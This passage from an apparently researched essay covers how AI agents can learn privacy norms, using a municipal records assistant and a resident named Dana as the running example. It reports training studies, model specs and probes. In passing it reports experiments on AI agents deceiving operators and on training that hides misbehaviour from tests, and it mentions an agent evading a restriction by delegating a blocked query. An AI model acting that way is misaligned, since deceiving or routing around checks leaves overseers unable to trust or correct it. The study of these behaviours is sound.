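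Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is, so training should use it directly. To collect such judgements, they had language models invent scenarios, each with an instruction from a user, the results of an agent's searches and a few remembered facts about the user. In other runs, the models drafted the agent's final message. The researchers kept a pair of drafts only if three models agreed that at least one draft leaked personal information.

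They then recruited people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The final dataset has 1,350 pairs of drafts and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotator marked whether each draft leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, chose the better draft, and explained the choice in writing.

Two annotators gave the same answer about a leak 78.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

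κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the training data, about 57.6% of the judgements were that a draft leaked. Two people who answered at random at that rate would agree about 51.2% of the time (0.576² + 0.424²). This gives:

κ = (0.784 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.56

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, so 0.56 is moderate. For omissions, annotators agreed almost as often (75.8%), but kappa was only 0.12. They marked few drafts as omitting anything, and two people marking drafts at random at the same low rate would agree about 72% of the time. They also saw the two drafts but not the records behind them, so they noticed a missing fact mainly when the other draft included it.

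The training method uses the written explanations as well as the labels. For each scenario, the model in training writes four new messages, and a second model, the judge, compares them in pairs. The judge gets the task, the two old drafts, everything the annotators wrote about those drafts, and the two new messages. It scores its preference between the new messages from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average score against the other three, so a message that scores 2, 1 and 0 earns 1. Very short messages lose points, so the model can't earn a high reward by saying almost nothing.

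Suppose an annotator writes that a plumber needs to know when Dana is out, but not that she is at the hospital. The judge could apply that explanation to a new message that mentions "her scan on Tuesday", even if nobody had put "scan" on a list.

The table shows how the models did on 200 scenarios kept out of training when they were tested without special privacy instructions. It includes GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model, for comparison.

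| Model and privacy training | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, lists | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, human annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, none | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, lists | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
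| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The annotations clearly helped. When Tamber and colleagues used an untrained judge without them, the models got worse. They also trained a judge on people's labels and preferences, then had it score messages without the annotations for each scenario. This judge correctly predicted which draft people preferred 77% to 83% of the time, but the models trained with it mostly learned to withhold more information.

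The advantage over lists is less certain. The test scenarios came from the same process as PrivacyAlign's training scenarios, and the models that graded the test were given PrivacyAlign's annotations. CI-RL trained on different, older data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better reward from the effect of more suitable examples. The models trained on human annotations also leaked less and were more helpful on PrivacyLens and CIMemories, which they had not trained on, although language models wrote many of the labels in those two tests. But in PiSAs, the test of shared office systems described earlier, a PrivacyAlign model did worse than the general models. Those models were probably much larger, so the gap likely reflects model size more than the training method.

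The graders are imperfect too. Tamber and colleagues labelled 30 of the test scenarios themselves and compared their labels with those of four model judges. The average kappa for leaks was 0.45 when the judges saw no annotations and 0.54 when they saw annotations for the other draft. The annotators' majority view had a kappa of 0.62. In a separate comparison, agreement between the judges rose much more, from 0.47 to 0.71, but this may be partly because they were all reading the same annotations.

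This training could help a city that wants to run a small model on its own computers, though the best model trained this way still produced a flawed message two times out of three. Tamber and colleagues trained only models with four to eight billion parameters (weights), so there is no evidence yet of how much the training would help a large model.

This training would also not correct some of the assistant's worst errors. In the scenarios, the searches are already done and the reward depends only on the final message, so the assistant could learn not to mention Dana's health notes to a plumber without learning not to open them. It would not learn to doubt a requester's identity either, because the annotators judged the content of a message to a stated recipient, not whether that recipient was an impostor.

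### Written principles

Training examples are unlikely to include a housing officer who turns out to be Dana's cousin. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prepare their models for unforeseen cases by writing down the principles they want the models to follow and the reasons for them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 29, 2026 revision of its Model Spec, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision adds a section on context, which covers earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the Spec now requires "contextual integrity" by name, because information that suits a private answer to a user may be out of place in an email or a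 shared document. In its example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

Under the same section, a model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should keep what a user has told it separate from what it has inferred, and state its assumption or ask in unclear or sensitive cases. It must not claim to have deleted something unless it knows that it has.

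*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the Spec with the old one. The Spec's highest-level rules, which users and developers can't override, now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A new note also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. If the health database rejected the assistant's query about Dana, this note would rule out asking another department's agent to run it.

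Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for the company's Claude models to read, describes the values and character Anthropic wants them to have. The version published in January 2026 has an unranked list of values for Claude to weigh when deciding whether to help, which includes access to information as well as individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance. Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help an operator (a business or other organisation that builds on the model) act illegally against its users, for instance through unauthorised data collection.

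That protection does little for Dana when a housing officer asks for her file, because the officer, not Dana, is using the assistant. She has to rely on more general passages about considering the interests of people Claude is not working for. A model could follow those passages well and still not know that, in Dana's city, tax records shouldn't be used in housing decisions, so the city would have to supply that rule.

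Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that criticism. A harder case would be an officer asking the assistant why it recommended a dry ground-floor flat for Dana. According to KIberblick, the Spec requires full and correct answers to questions about how a model used context. A full answer would disclose Dana's asthma, which the officer has no right to know about. The assistant could truthfully reply that the recommendation rests on a record it may not share, but even that would reveal something about Dana.

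Both companies admit that their models sometimes depart from these documents. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the Spec as a "north star" for improving the models.

### How principles get into the weights

A model must be trained to follow a published document. The standard method, according to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), is to train it on demonstrations, which are examples of responses that fit the document. Demonstrations show what to do but can leave the reason unclear. Suppose that in the city's examples, the assistant sends officers the rent ledger but withholds the health visitor's notes. A model could learn that health information is secret, or that information should stay in the setting where people gave it. Both rules fit every example, but the first rule would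 wrongly deny Dana her own notes and let an officer search the neighbours' complaints for evidence against her.

Li and colleagues tried to influence which rule a model learns by training it on invented documents that discussed its Spec, after its general training on text but before the demonstrations. Models given identical demonstrations could end up with different values, depending on which Spec their documents had discussed. If the result holds for privacy, the city's developers should explain to the model why the notes stay with the health visitor before showing it examples of withholding them.

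In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. The experiments concerned misalignment, behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, such as an agent deceiving its operator. Training on situations that closely resembled a test reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

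Other training carried over to situations that looked different. In one experiment, after the model was trained to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped, although neither resembled the tests. Anthropic concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that its best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others or gave it a richer description of its intended character.

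A comparable exercise for the records assistant would be to advise a clerk who is tempted to look up a former spouse, and to explain why having a login does not make that right. This might help more than training on another thousand example emails to plumbers. But Anthropic's experiments did not measure privacy leaks, which are often a different kind of failure from deceiving an operator. Most people would usually recognise that deception as wrong, whereas an agent that mentions a hospital appointment to a plumber may not have noticed that it was disclosing anything, and a good explanation of why privacy matters may not fix that.

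A model trained on written principles can still leak often. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 34.1% of the PrivacyAlign test scenarios without special privacy instructions and in 22.8% with them. Nobody has published results for the same model trained without the constitution, so we can't tell from these figures how much the constitution helped.

A municipal records office differs greatly from the situations in Anthropic's experiments, and some of the training in those experiments failed to carry over even to Anthropic's own audits. Until it has checked, the city should therefore assume that a model's good behaviour elsewhere will not carry over to its records office.

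The tests have to cover different situations from the training. If the city trains the assistant on emails to contractors, it should also test what the assistant saves to memory, which records it opens, and how it responds when a database rejects a query. If the assistant only scores better on more emails to contractors, that could be the kind of improvement that Anthropic found misleading.

### Whether the norms are already inside the model

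Models often break privacy norms that they can state correctly, so training might need to connect a model's existing knowledge to its behavior rather than add new knowledge. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) looked for that knowledge inside four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers gave the models 500 pairs of short descriptions of information flows. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist in the first description and with friends at a dinner party in the second. The researchers then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict from the activations alone whether a flow is appropriate.

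At the best layer, the probe separated the two kinds of flow perfectly, but the researchers built the descriptions from templates, so it may have succeeded by detecting phrases like "dinner party". Cases from ConfAIde, the benchmark described earlier, are a better test because the probe was not trained on them. It scored up to 0.84 on those cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the activations contain some information about whether a flow is appropriate, though not a complete set of norms.

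The researchers also found separate patterns in the activations for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle, which are three of the five parameters of contextual integrity. This shows that a model distinguishes a specialist from a journalist and a diagnosis from a salary, but not that it represents which recipient may learn the diagnosis.

One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, nevertheless revealed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, half of which called for secrecy. To reduce this, the researchers used steering, which changes the activations while the model is running and leaves its weights alone. At selected layers they replaced the activations h with

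h′ = h + α(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the directions associated with the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle, and α sets the strength of the push. In the role-plays, leakage fell to 0.5%, and 90% of the responses followed the norm. (The paper's results table gives the leakage as 5.0%, but only 0.5% matches the 98.8% improvement it reports.) If 0.5% is right, nearly all the remaining failures were refusals to share something appropriate or responses that made little sense.

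Although the directions came entirely from invented examples, steering also reduced leakage for most models on 270 ConfAIde scenarios about keeping confidences. With α = 1, leakage fell from 24.1% to zero for Llama 3.1, from 25.9% to 1.9% for Mistral and from 38.5% to 15.2% for Qwen 2.5, but rose from 23.7% to 43.3% for Llama 2. At half strength, steering Llama 3.1 with only one of the three directions raised its leakage to between 53.3% and 62.6%, depending on the direction, whereas using all three reduced it to 2.6%.

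Low leakage on these scenarios could be the result of refusals, and Wang, Xiong and Shu found that steering in three directions at once can make a model's responses worse in general. The steering is also the same whoever is asking, so the assistant might become more guarded with Dana as well as her former partner, even though Dana is entitled to her records.

The city could use the probe as an alarm instead of changing the activations. If the probe classed a flow as inappropriate while the assistant was drafting a message, the software could hold the message for an employee to check. The city would have to run the model itself or rent it from a company that provided access to the activations. At a score of 0.84, the probe would rank an inappropriate flow as more acceptable than an appropriate one in about one comparison out of six, so it would miss some leaks and hold back some rent ledgers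 that officers are entitled to see.

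## Whether ethical norms can be learned from data

Language models can often state privacy norms correctly, so they pick up at least some of these norms from text. It is less clear that a model could learn from text what it ought to do. Researchers have approached this question most directly by collecting many moral judgements and training models to predict them.

### Verdicts from a forum

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) uses data from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote in the comments. The collection has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes. In one anecdote, the writer said "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesman and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesman.

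In a sample of the data, voters blamed someone other than the writer in 54.4% of votes and the writer in 29.8%. In the rest, they blamed everybody or nobody, or asked for more information. The writers told only their own side, which may explain part of the imbalance.

Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how the votes would divide. A predicted chance of 50% that the writer is in the wrong could mean that voters will split evenly, or that they will agree and the model can't tell which way. To separate the two, one version of the model gives each possible verdict j a positive number αⱼ. The predicted share of votes for that verdict is

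αⱼ / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

and a larger total means the model is surer of the shares. With two verdicts, the values (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but only the second pair is confident of it. The city's assistant could use this distinction. If residents disagree about a disclosure, the city needs to set a rule, whereas if the model is merely ignorant, more information might help.

The models did badly on the anecdotes but much better on a second set of 10,000 pairs of simple actions, where they had to pick the less ethical action in each pair. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models struggled more with following complicated stories than with making basic ethical judgements. They describe their work as descriptive ethics, which studies what people judge to be right or wrong, rather than prescriptive ethics, which concerns what people ought to do.

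### Delphi

Two of the same researchers, Le Bras and Choi, then helped build Delphi. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented it as an experiment in teaching a machine moral sense. A user typed a short description of an act, and Delphi classed the act as good, bad or a matter of discretion and added a phrase such as "It's rude". The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. Most came from an earlier collection of rules of thumb about everyday life, and the rest from short moral stories, clear-cut ethical cases and social media posts labelled for prejudice.

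The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that Delphi matched the workers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples. Its answers could take account of added details. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Without examples in their prompts, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching. But part of Delphi's lead probably came from training on the kind of question and answer used in the test. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data.

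The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found its weaknesses. According to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned drunk driving but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make it approve of anything, including genocide. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the website added a disclaimer within days, after visitors got racist and sexist answers.

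Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the share fell to 0.2%. Delphi had evidently learned something about the difference between how people are treated and how most of its annotators thought they should be treated.

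Delphi's developers called it descriptive because they built it to predict people's judgements, and they published the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They preferred examples to rules partly because rules conflict, as when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings. Learning from many people's verdicts also left less room for the developers' own values. They traced the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for people's moral principles in their judgements of many cases. Since nobody had written down Delphi's principles, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) looked for them by giving Delphi standard ethics questionnaires.

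*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) rejects the label "descriptive" for Delphi. A survey can report that most people disapprove of something, but Delphi told users "You shouldn't". The paper argues that a system that issues moral judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. It also objects that the Norm Bank treats other kinds of advice as morality. For example, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Nobody can argue with Delphi about its verdicts or hold it responsible for them.

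Different wording would answer part of this criticism, because "most people we asked would call this rude" describes people's opinions. But the city's assistant has to act, and if it withholds Dana's health-visit notes because a model predicts that people would disapprove of sending them, the city is using the prediction as a rule and is responsible for that choice.

Later models learned to predict everyday norms without a dataset made to teach them morality. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of a sample of these combinations from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings. Its predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings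 were. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is also estimating a shared standard. Even if they are wrong about this, the result is strong evidence that a machine can learn from text what a population considers appropriate.

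### From "is" to "ought"

The main objection to learning ethics from data would apply even to a model that predicted every human judgement perfectly. It runs as follows:

1. Data record what people do, say and believe.
2. No set of purely descriptive premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be done.
3. Therefore data alone cannot tell a machine what it ought to do.

The second premise comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* discusses the passage as the source of the claim that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is". For example, the fact that most housing officers read health notes doesn't imply that they should. Nor does the fact that most residents object imply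 that they shouldn't, unless one adds the premise that residents' objections ought to count.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, state the premise more exactly. Let Nc mean that a conclusion is normative, Gc that the premises fully ground it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. Then

(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

They include Gc because of a logical trick. "Officers read health notes" validly implies "either officers read health notes or they ought to", since an "either … or" statement is true whenever one half is. The conclusion contains an "ought", but the premise doesn't support that half.

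The first premise is easier to challenge, since the text used to train models is full of normative statements like "You shouldn't read other people's letters". But the data show only that somebody wrote the sentence. People have also written that wives should hand their letters to their husbands. Anyone who accepts one of these sentences and rejects the other is using a standard that did not come from the data.

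Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a machine can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. Gabriel points out that developers who hope to avoid choosing principles by having the machine learn from a good person, or from everyone, must still choose the good person, or decide whether "everyone" includes people whose conduct is plainly unethical.

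*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good manners because its designers had it watch polite people, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to shove. The designers' own standards shaped what it learned through their choice of data, which is easy to miss. The same would happen if the city trained its assistant on officers' past look-ups after deleting those made by snoopers.

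Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that behaviour is ambiguous. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to conform, or may have misunderstood the options. Spizzirri holds that no amount of further behavioural data would settle which. That seems too strong, because most of these are factual questions, and developers can investigate them by asking people for their reasons or repeating the test a month later. But Spizzirri is right that more data would not settle whether a reason is a good one. A caseload list might show that a clerk had no work reason to open Dana's file, but it would not show that curiosity is a bad reason to open it.

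### Replies to the argument

The simplest reply is to add the missing premise:

1. The assistant ought to do what residents judge right after informed reflection.
2. After informed reflection, residents judge that housing officers should not read health-visit notes to decide disputes.
3. Therefore the assistant ought not to show officers the notes for that purpose.

This argument is valid, and surveys or assemblies could support its second premise. But the first premise did not come from data, so anyone who gives this reply concedes the original conclusion. The concession may be minor, because every rule the city follows rests on some normative premise, and "respect residents' considered judgement" is more plausible than many.

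In 2018, Kim and colleagues criticized a cruder version of this view, that "machines should have our values". They called it self-defeating because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another. Most people cheat a little, for instance, and a machine that copied them would too. Limiting the values to considered judgements removes some of these problems, but someone must then say what makes a judgement considered, and time and debate don't guarantee a good one. The delegates to a Pennsylvania constitutional convention that Kim and colleagues cite had every opportunity to reflect, and they voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

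Another reply is that the model could predict the judgements people would endorse if they knew the facts, heard the objections and made their views consistent, rather than their present judgements. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, after Rawls, who came to think that principles of justice and common opinions should correct each other. Gabriel similarly proposes looking for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, since people disagree about which moral theory is true.

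Hume's objection does not apply to a model that only predicts such judgements, because its predictions are not claims about what anyone ought to do. The objection does apply once the city acts on the predictions. One could answer it by holding that "right" means "what people would endorse on reflection". Some philosophers hold views of this kind, but they defend them with philosophical arguments, and a larger Norm Bank would not show that the views are correct.

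A further, practical difficulty is that no dataset records what people would think after reflection they have not done. Their present judgements are evidence of this, and Delphi's better answers to statements with "should" suggest that those judgements reflect some ideals as well as habits. But to check the predictions, the city would have to get some residents to deliberate and see what they concluded.

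The most natural reply to this objection is that children also learn right and wrong from examples. Parents praise sharing and scold a child for reading a sister's diary, and this mostly works. Kim and colleagues accept that trainers could similarly reward a machine for behaviour they already consider right. But they argue that this doesn't answer the objection, because how someone came to hold a belief is different from what justifies it. For example, a child may learn from a parent's scolding that reading a diary is wrong, but the scolding doesn't make it wrong.

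This distinction makes the argument easier to defend by narrowing its conclusion. The argument shows that fitting the examples does not justify what a machine learns from them, so the people who chose the examples need some other reason to trust the result. It does not show that the machine will behave badly or that it can't arrive at correct moral views, which it may learn from good examples, as children do. Children can also demand reasons from their parents and sometimes conclude that their parents were wrong. A model trained on written principles may be able to argue in a similar way, but its developers still have to decide which of its objections to accept.

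So the argument survives all three replies, but only as a claim about justification. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, draw a distinction that helps here. One task is to predict the distribution

P(j | q, π)

which is how often people in a population π would give judgement j on question q. The other is to derive a judgement from the principles of a moral theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. It might predict exactly how many residents would object to sending Dana's notes without being able to give a sound reason for withholding them. It might also reason soundly from a principle that most residents reject. Kierans and colleagues find that most tests of machine morality measure only the first ability.

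### What text leaves out about privacy

Even the descriptive task is harder for privacy than for manners at a job interview. One reason is reporting bias, which means that people write about some events much more often than others. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. Lourie and colleagues cite 2013 research on this bias as a reason to think that both fiction and non-fiction misrepresent the situations people actually face. They used a forum to get closer to real life, but people bring only certain problems to a forum.

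If the bias extends to secrets, it would be severe, because a kept secret seldom produces any text. No study cited here measures this, so what follows is inference. Suppose that people share a confidence they should keep in a fraction d of cases. Let r be the chance that someone writes about a broken confidence and k the chance that someone writes about a kept one. Among the cases that reach the page, the share of broken confidences is

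dr / (dr + (1 − d)k).

If people break 1% of confidences, and someone writes about one in five broken confidences but only one in a thousand kept ones, then broken confidences make up 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00099), or about 67%, of those written about. A model that treated frequencies in writing as actual frequencies would predict that people usually break confidences.

A city's access logs have the same defect. They list only the files clerks opened, not those they were tempted to open but left alone. They also record snooping and honest work in the same format. Nothing in the Toronto employee's 160 look-ups marked them as wrong until the commissioner received a report. An assistant trained to imitate such logs would learn that staff sometimes open the files of people who share a surname or an old address with someone they know.

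Gossip poses a similar problem in ordinary messages. People often pass on news about friends' divorces and illnesses, and much of this is harmless or even kind. The same message about a divorce might be a request for help or a betrayal, depending on the terms on which the friend shared the news. Those terms are the transmission principle, and they often go unstated. If Maria writes to her sister Dana about a miscarriage, they are unlikely to write down that the news goes no further. A model given Maria's letter and Dana's later messages would have the information but might have no record of the understanding between them.

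Models may be able to learn privacy norms even if people rarely write them down. Strimling and colleagues note that everyday norms are typically unwritten too, and the models predicted them very well. People also complain in writing when someone breaks a norm. A post that says "She told my landlord about my depression" reports a disclosure, and the anger in the rest of the post is evidence that it should not have happened. A model may therefore learn the norm from complaints, even though they exaggerate how often people break it. This is a good reason to train an assistant on judgements about disclosures, as Tamber and colleagues did, instead of on the disclosures themselves.

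It is unclear how far the good results extend to privacy. The 37 behaviours that Strimling and colleagues used include belching, singing and taking a selfie, but none consists of telling one person something about another. They are mostly things bystanders can see and comment on. Some of the worst errors may also reflect what people choose to write about. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people gave it 6.43. Perhaps writers mention reading in church mainly when someone is reading the wrong thing, and leave out the many people reading prayers. But this reporting bias would not obviously explain why the model also overrated drinking water at a job interview.

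*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared how models and people expect observers to respond when someone breaks a norm. The models expected more punishment and intervention than people did, and people preferred restraint. One possible explanation is that people tell stories about confronting an offender more often than about letting the matter pass, so restraint is underrepresented in training text. The paper does not establish this cause, and training after the text-prediction stage might produce the same pattern. If the explanation is right, discretion would be among the hardest virtues for a model to learn from text.

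### Combining principles with learned recognition

An obvious answer is to use both data and principles, if data can't justify a principle and a principle isn't enough to identify the cases it covers. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine them, and these would handle Dana's file differently. Suppose the officer deciding her mould claim asks for the whole file, and the city has adopted the principle that nobody may use against a resident what that resident told a health visitor in confidence.

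In one design, the assistant learns norms from past practice, and added rules forbid certain actions. The assistant would study which records officers usually receive in disputes, but a rule would stop it from sending the health-visit notes. Kim and colleagues object that the machine would still learn its other norms from whatever people happen to do. The rules stop only the violations that somebody foresaw, so if officers have long searched neighbours' complaints for anything useful, the assistant would send the complaints, including the remark that Dana's bins overflowed while she was in hospital.

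Delphi's creators built DelphiHybrid to let rules and learned judgements correct one another. The system first paraphrases a situation and splits it into parts. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then marks contradictory pairs of verdicts and searches for the overall judgement that best fits the constraints. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict on "achieve a greater good" was positive, but DelphiHybrid discarded that verdict as inconsistent with the others and judged the whole negative. DelphiHybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on provocative questions from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

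For the officer's request, such a system might give approving verdicts on "helping a colleague" and "settling a tenant's claim" and a disapproving verdict on "showing a landlord notes about depression", and apply the city's principle to the whole request. An employee could see which verdict decided the outcome, which was impossible with Delphi alone. But if the city gave its principle the same weight as each learned verdict, several approving verdicts might outweigh it, so the city would need to decide which rules can be overridden.

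Kim and colleagues want to separate the roles of principles and observation more strictly. In their design, principles state the conditions an action must meet, and observation is used to check whether it meets them. One principle requires that a person's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same. A shoplifter who steals a watch because it is easy to get away with fails this test, because shops would tighten security if everyone did it. A clerk who reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity, expecting not to be caught, would also fail if widespread snooping led the city to audit its logs.

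This principle can't be the whole explanation, because whether the clerk fails depends on what the city would do. A clerk in a city that never audits anything might reasonably expect to get away with snooping even then, but it would still be wrong. Kim and colleagues also propose respect for autonomy and the maximisation of utility, and autonomy seems to better explain what is wrong with reading Dana's file.

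Their division of labour is useful even to someone who doubts those principles, because it gives data about norms a legitimate role. Kim and colleagues observe that people's moral opinions can be among the facts needed to apply a principle. Privacy has many such cases. Whether a disclosure betrays Dana depends partly on what she could expect when she spoke, which depends on what people in her city generally expect of health visitors. Under the city's principle, confidences matter, and a model trained on residents' judgements can help identify what counts as one. Contextual integrity similarly provides a reason to respect established norms, and applying it requires finding out what those norms are.

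Under this design, the assistant would send the officer the rent ledger and the surveyor's report. It would withhold the visit notes because Dana gave the information in confidence and the officer could use it against her. It would also have to notice that the neighbour's remark reveals a hospital stay, although it appears in a complaint and nobody labelled it as medical. Kierans and colleagues call this the feature problem. Before applying any norm, a system must work out which details of a situation are morally relevant, and researchers have no general method for doing this. If the assistant missed the reference to the hospital stay, it would send the remark to the officer even if its principle was flawless.

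The principle may need revision. Spizzirri worries mainly about values that developers fix once and never reopen. For example, an assistant that must get a user's consent may become so good at winning trust that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and a rule requiring only a "yes" would not catch the change. Learned judgements can help expose such failures. Suppose the city tightens its rule so that no information from a health visitor may reach the housing office. A contractor is about to treat Dana's walls with a spray that could set off her asthma, and a model trained on residents' judgements predicts that nearly all of them would want the contractor warned. The prediction gives the city a reason to reconsider the rule, though it doesn't prove the rule wrong. In the meantime, an employee can ring Dana and ask whether to warn the contractor.

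## Whose privacy norms a model learns

Residents of Dana's city would disagree about whether telling a contractor about her asthma betrays a confidence. What a model learns from their judgements therefore depends on whom its developers ask and how they combine conflicting answers.

### How far people agree about what is private

People disagree considerably about how private even short texts are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included work emails, medical questions, customer reviews and posts about mental health. Each person rated 20 texts, so each text received about 55 ratings. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

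The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but also works when people have rated different texts. Alpha was 0.39 across all participants. The average for pairs of participants was 0.54, but two people who each rate 20 of 250 texts share only about 1.6 texts (20 × 20 / 250), so the overall figure is more reliable.

Some of the disagreement was about what "private" means. One participant called any text harmless if it did not identify its writer. Others judged by the topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be. Average ratings hardly differed between continents (2.2 to 2.4), so the disagreement was mainly between individuals.

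The larger models' ratings agreed closely with the average rating for each text, but they agreed with individual participants' ratings only about as well as the participants agreed with one another. This is partly because an average can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a text 2 and the other half give it 4, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but matches none of the raters. The city could use such a model to estimate residents' average view, but not to predict Dana's.

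On average, the models rated the texts as slightly more private than people did (2.6 against 2.4). Small models account for most of the difference. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 3.6, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 2.1 or 2.2, below the human average.

These findings concern privacy only in a narrow sense. The participants saw a text without being told who would receive it or why, so they were rating how secret its contents seemed. Even if they had all given Dana's rent arrears a 4, her housing officer would still be entitled to see that information.

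### Disagreement within and between countries

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can represent disagreement about norms. Both cover everyday norms, such as table manners, but neither measures privacy norms.

For *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used 63 situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's preference. In one, a dinner guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do themselves and what people would consider appropriate, which gave 4,098 judgements.

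Participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. Perhaps people see more exceptions to the customs they know best. If so, a statement such as "people in this country consider health visits confidential" may describe how the country looks to outsiders.

Borah and colleagues then put the same questions to six models. GPT-5.4-mini was best at choosing what most people chose, but no model was good at identifying which situations divided people. The correlation between the variation in a model's answers and people's disagreement was at most 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender did not consistently help. Five of the six models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

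The study also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training made Llama more likely to put personal preferences ahead of custom, and Mistral less likely. A model's norms therefore depend on its developers' later choices as well as on the text it first learned from.

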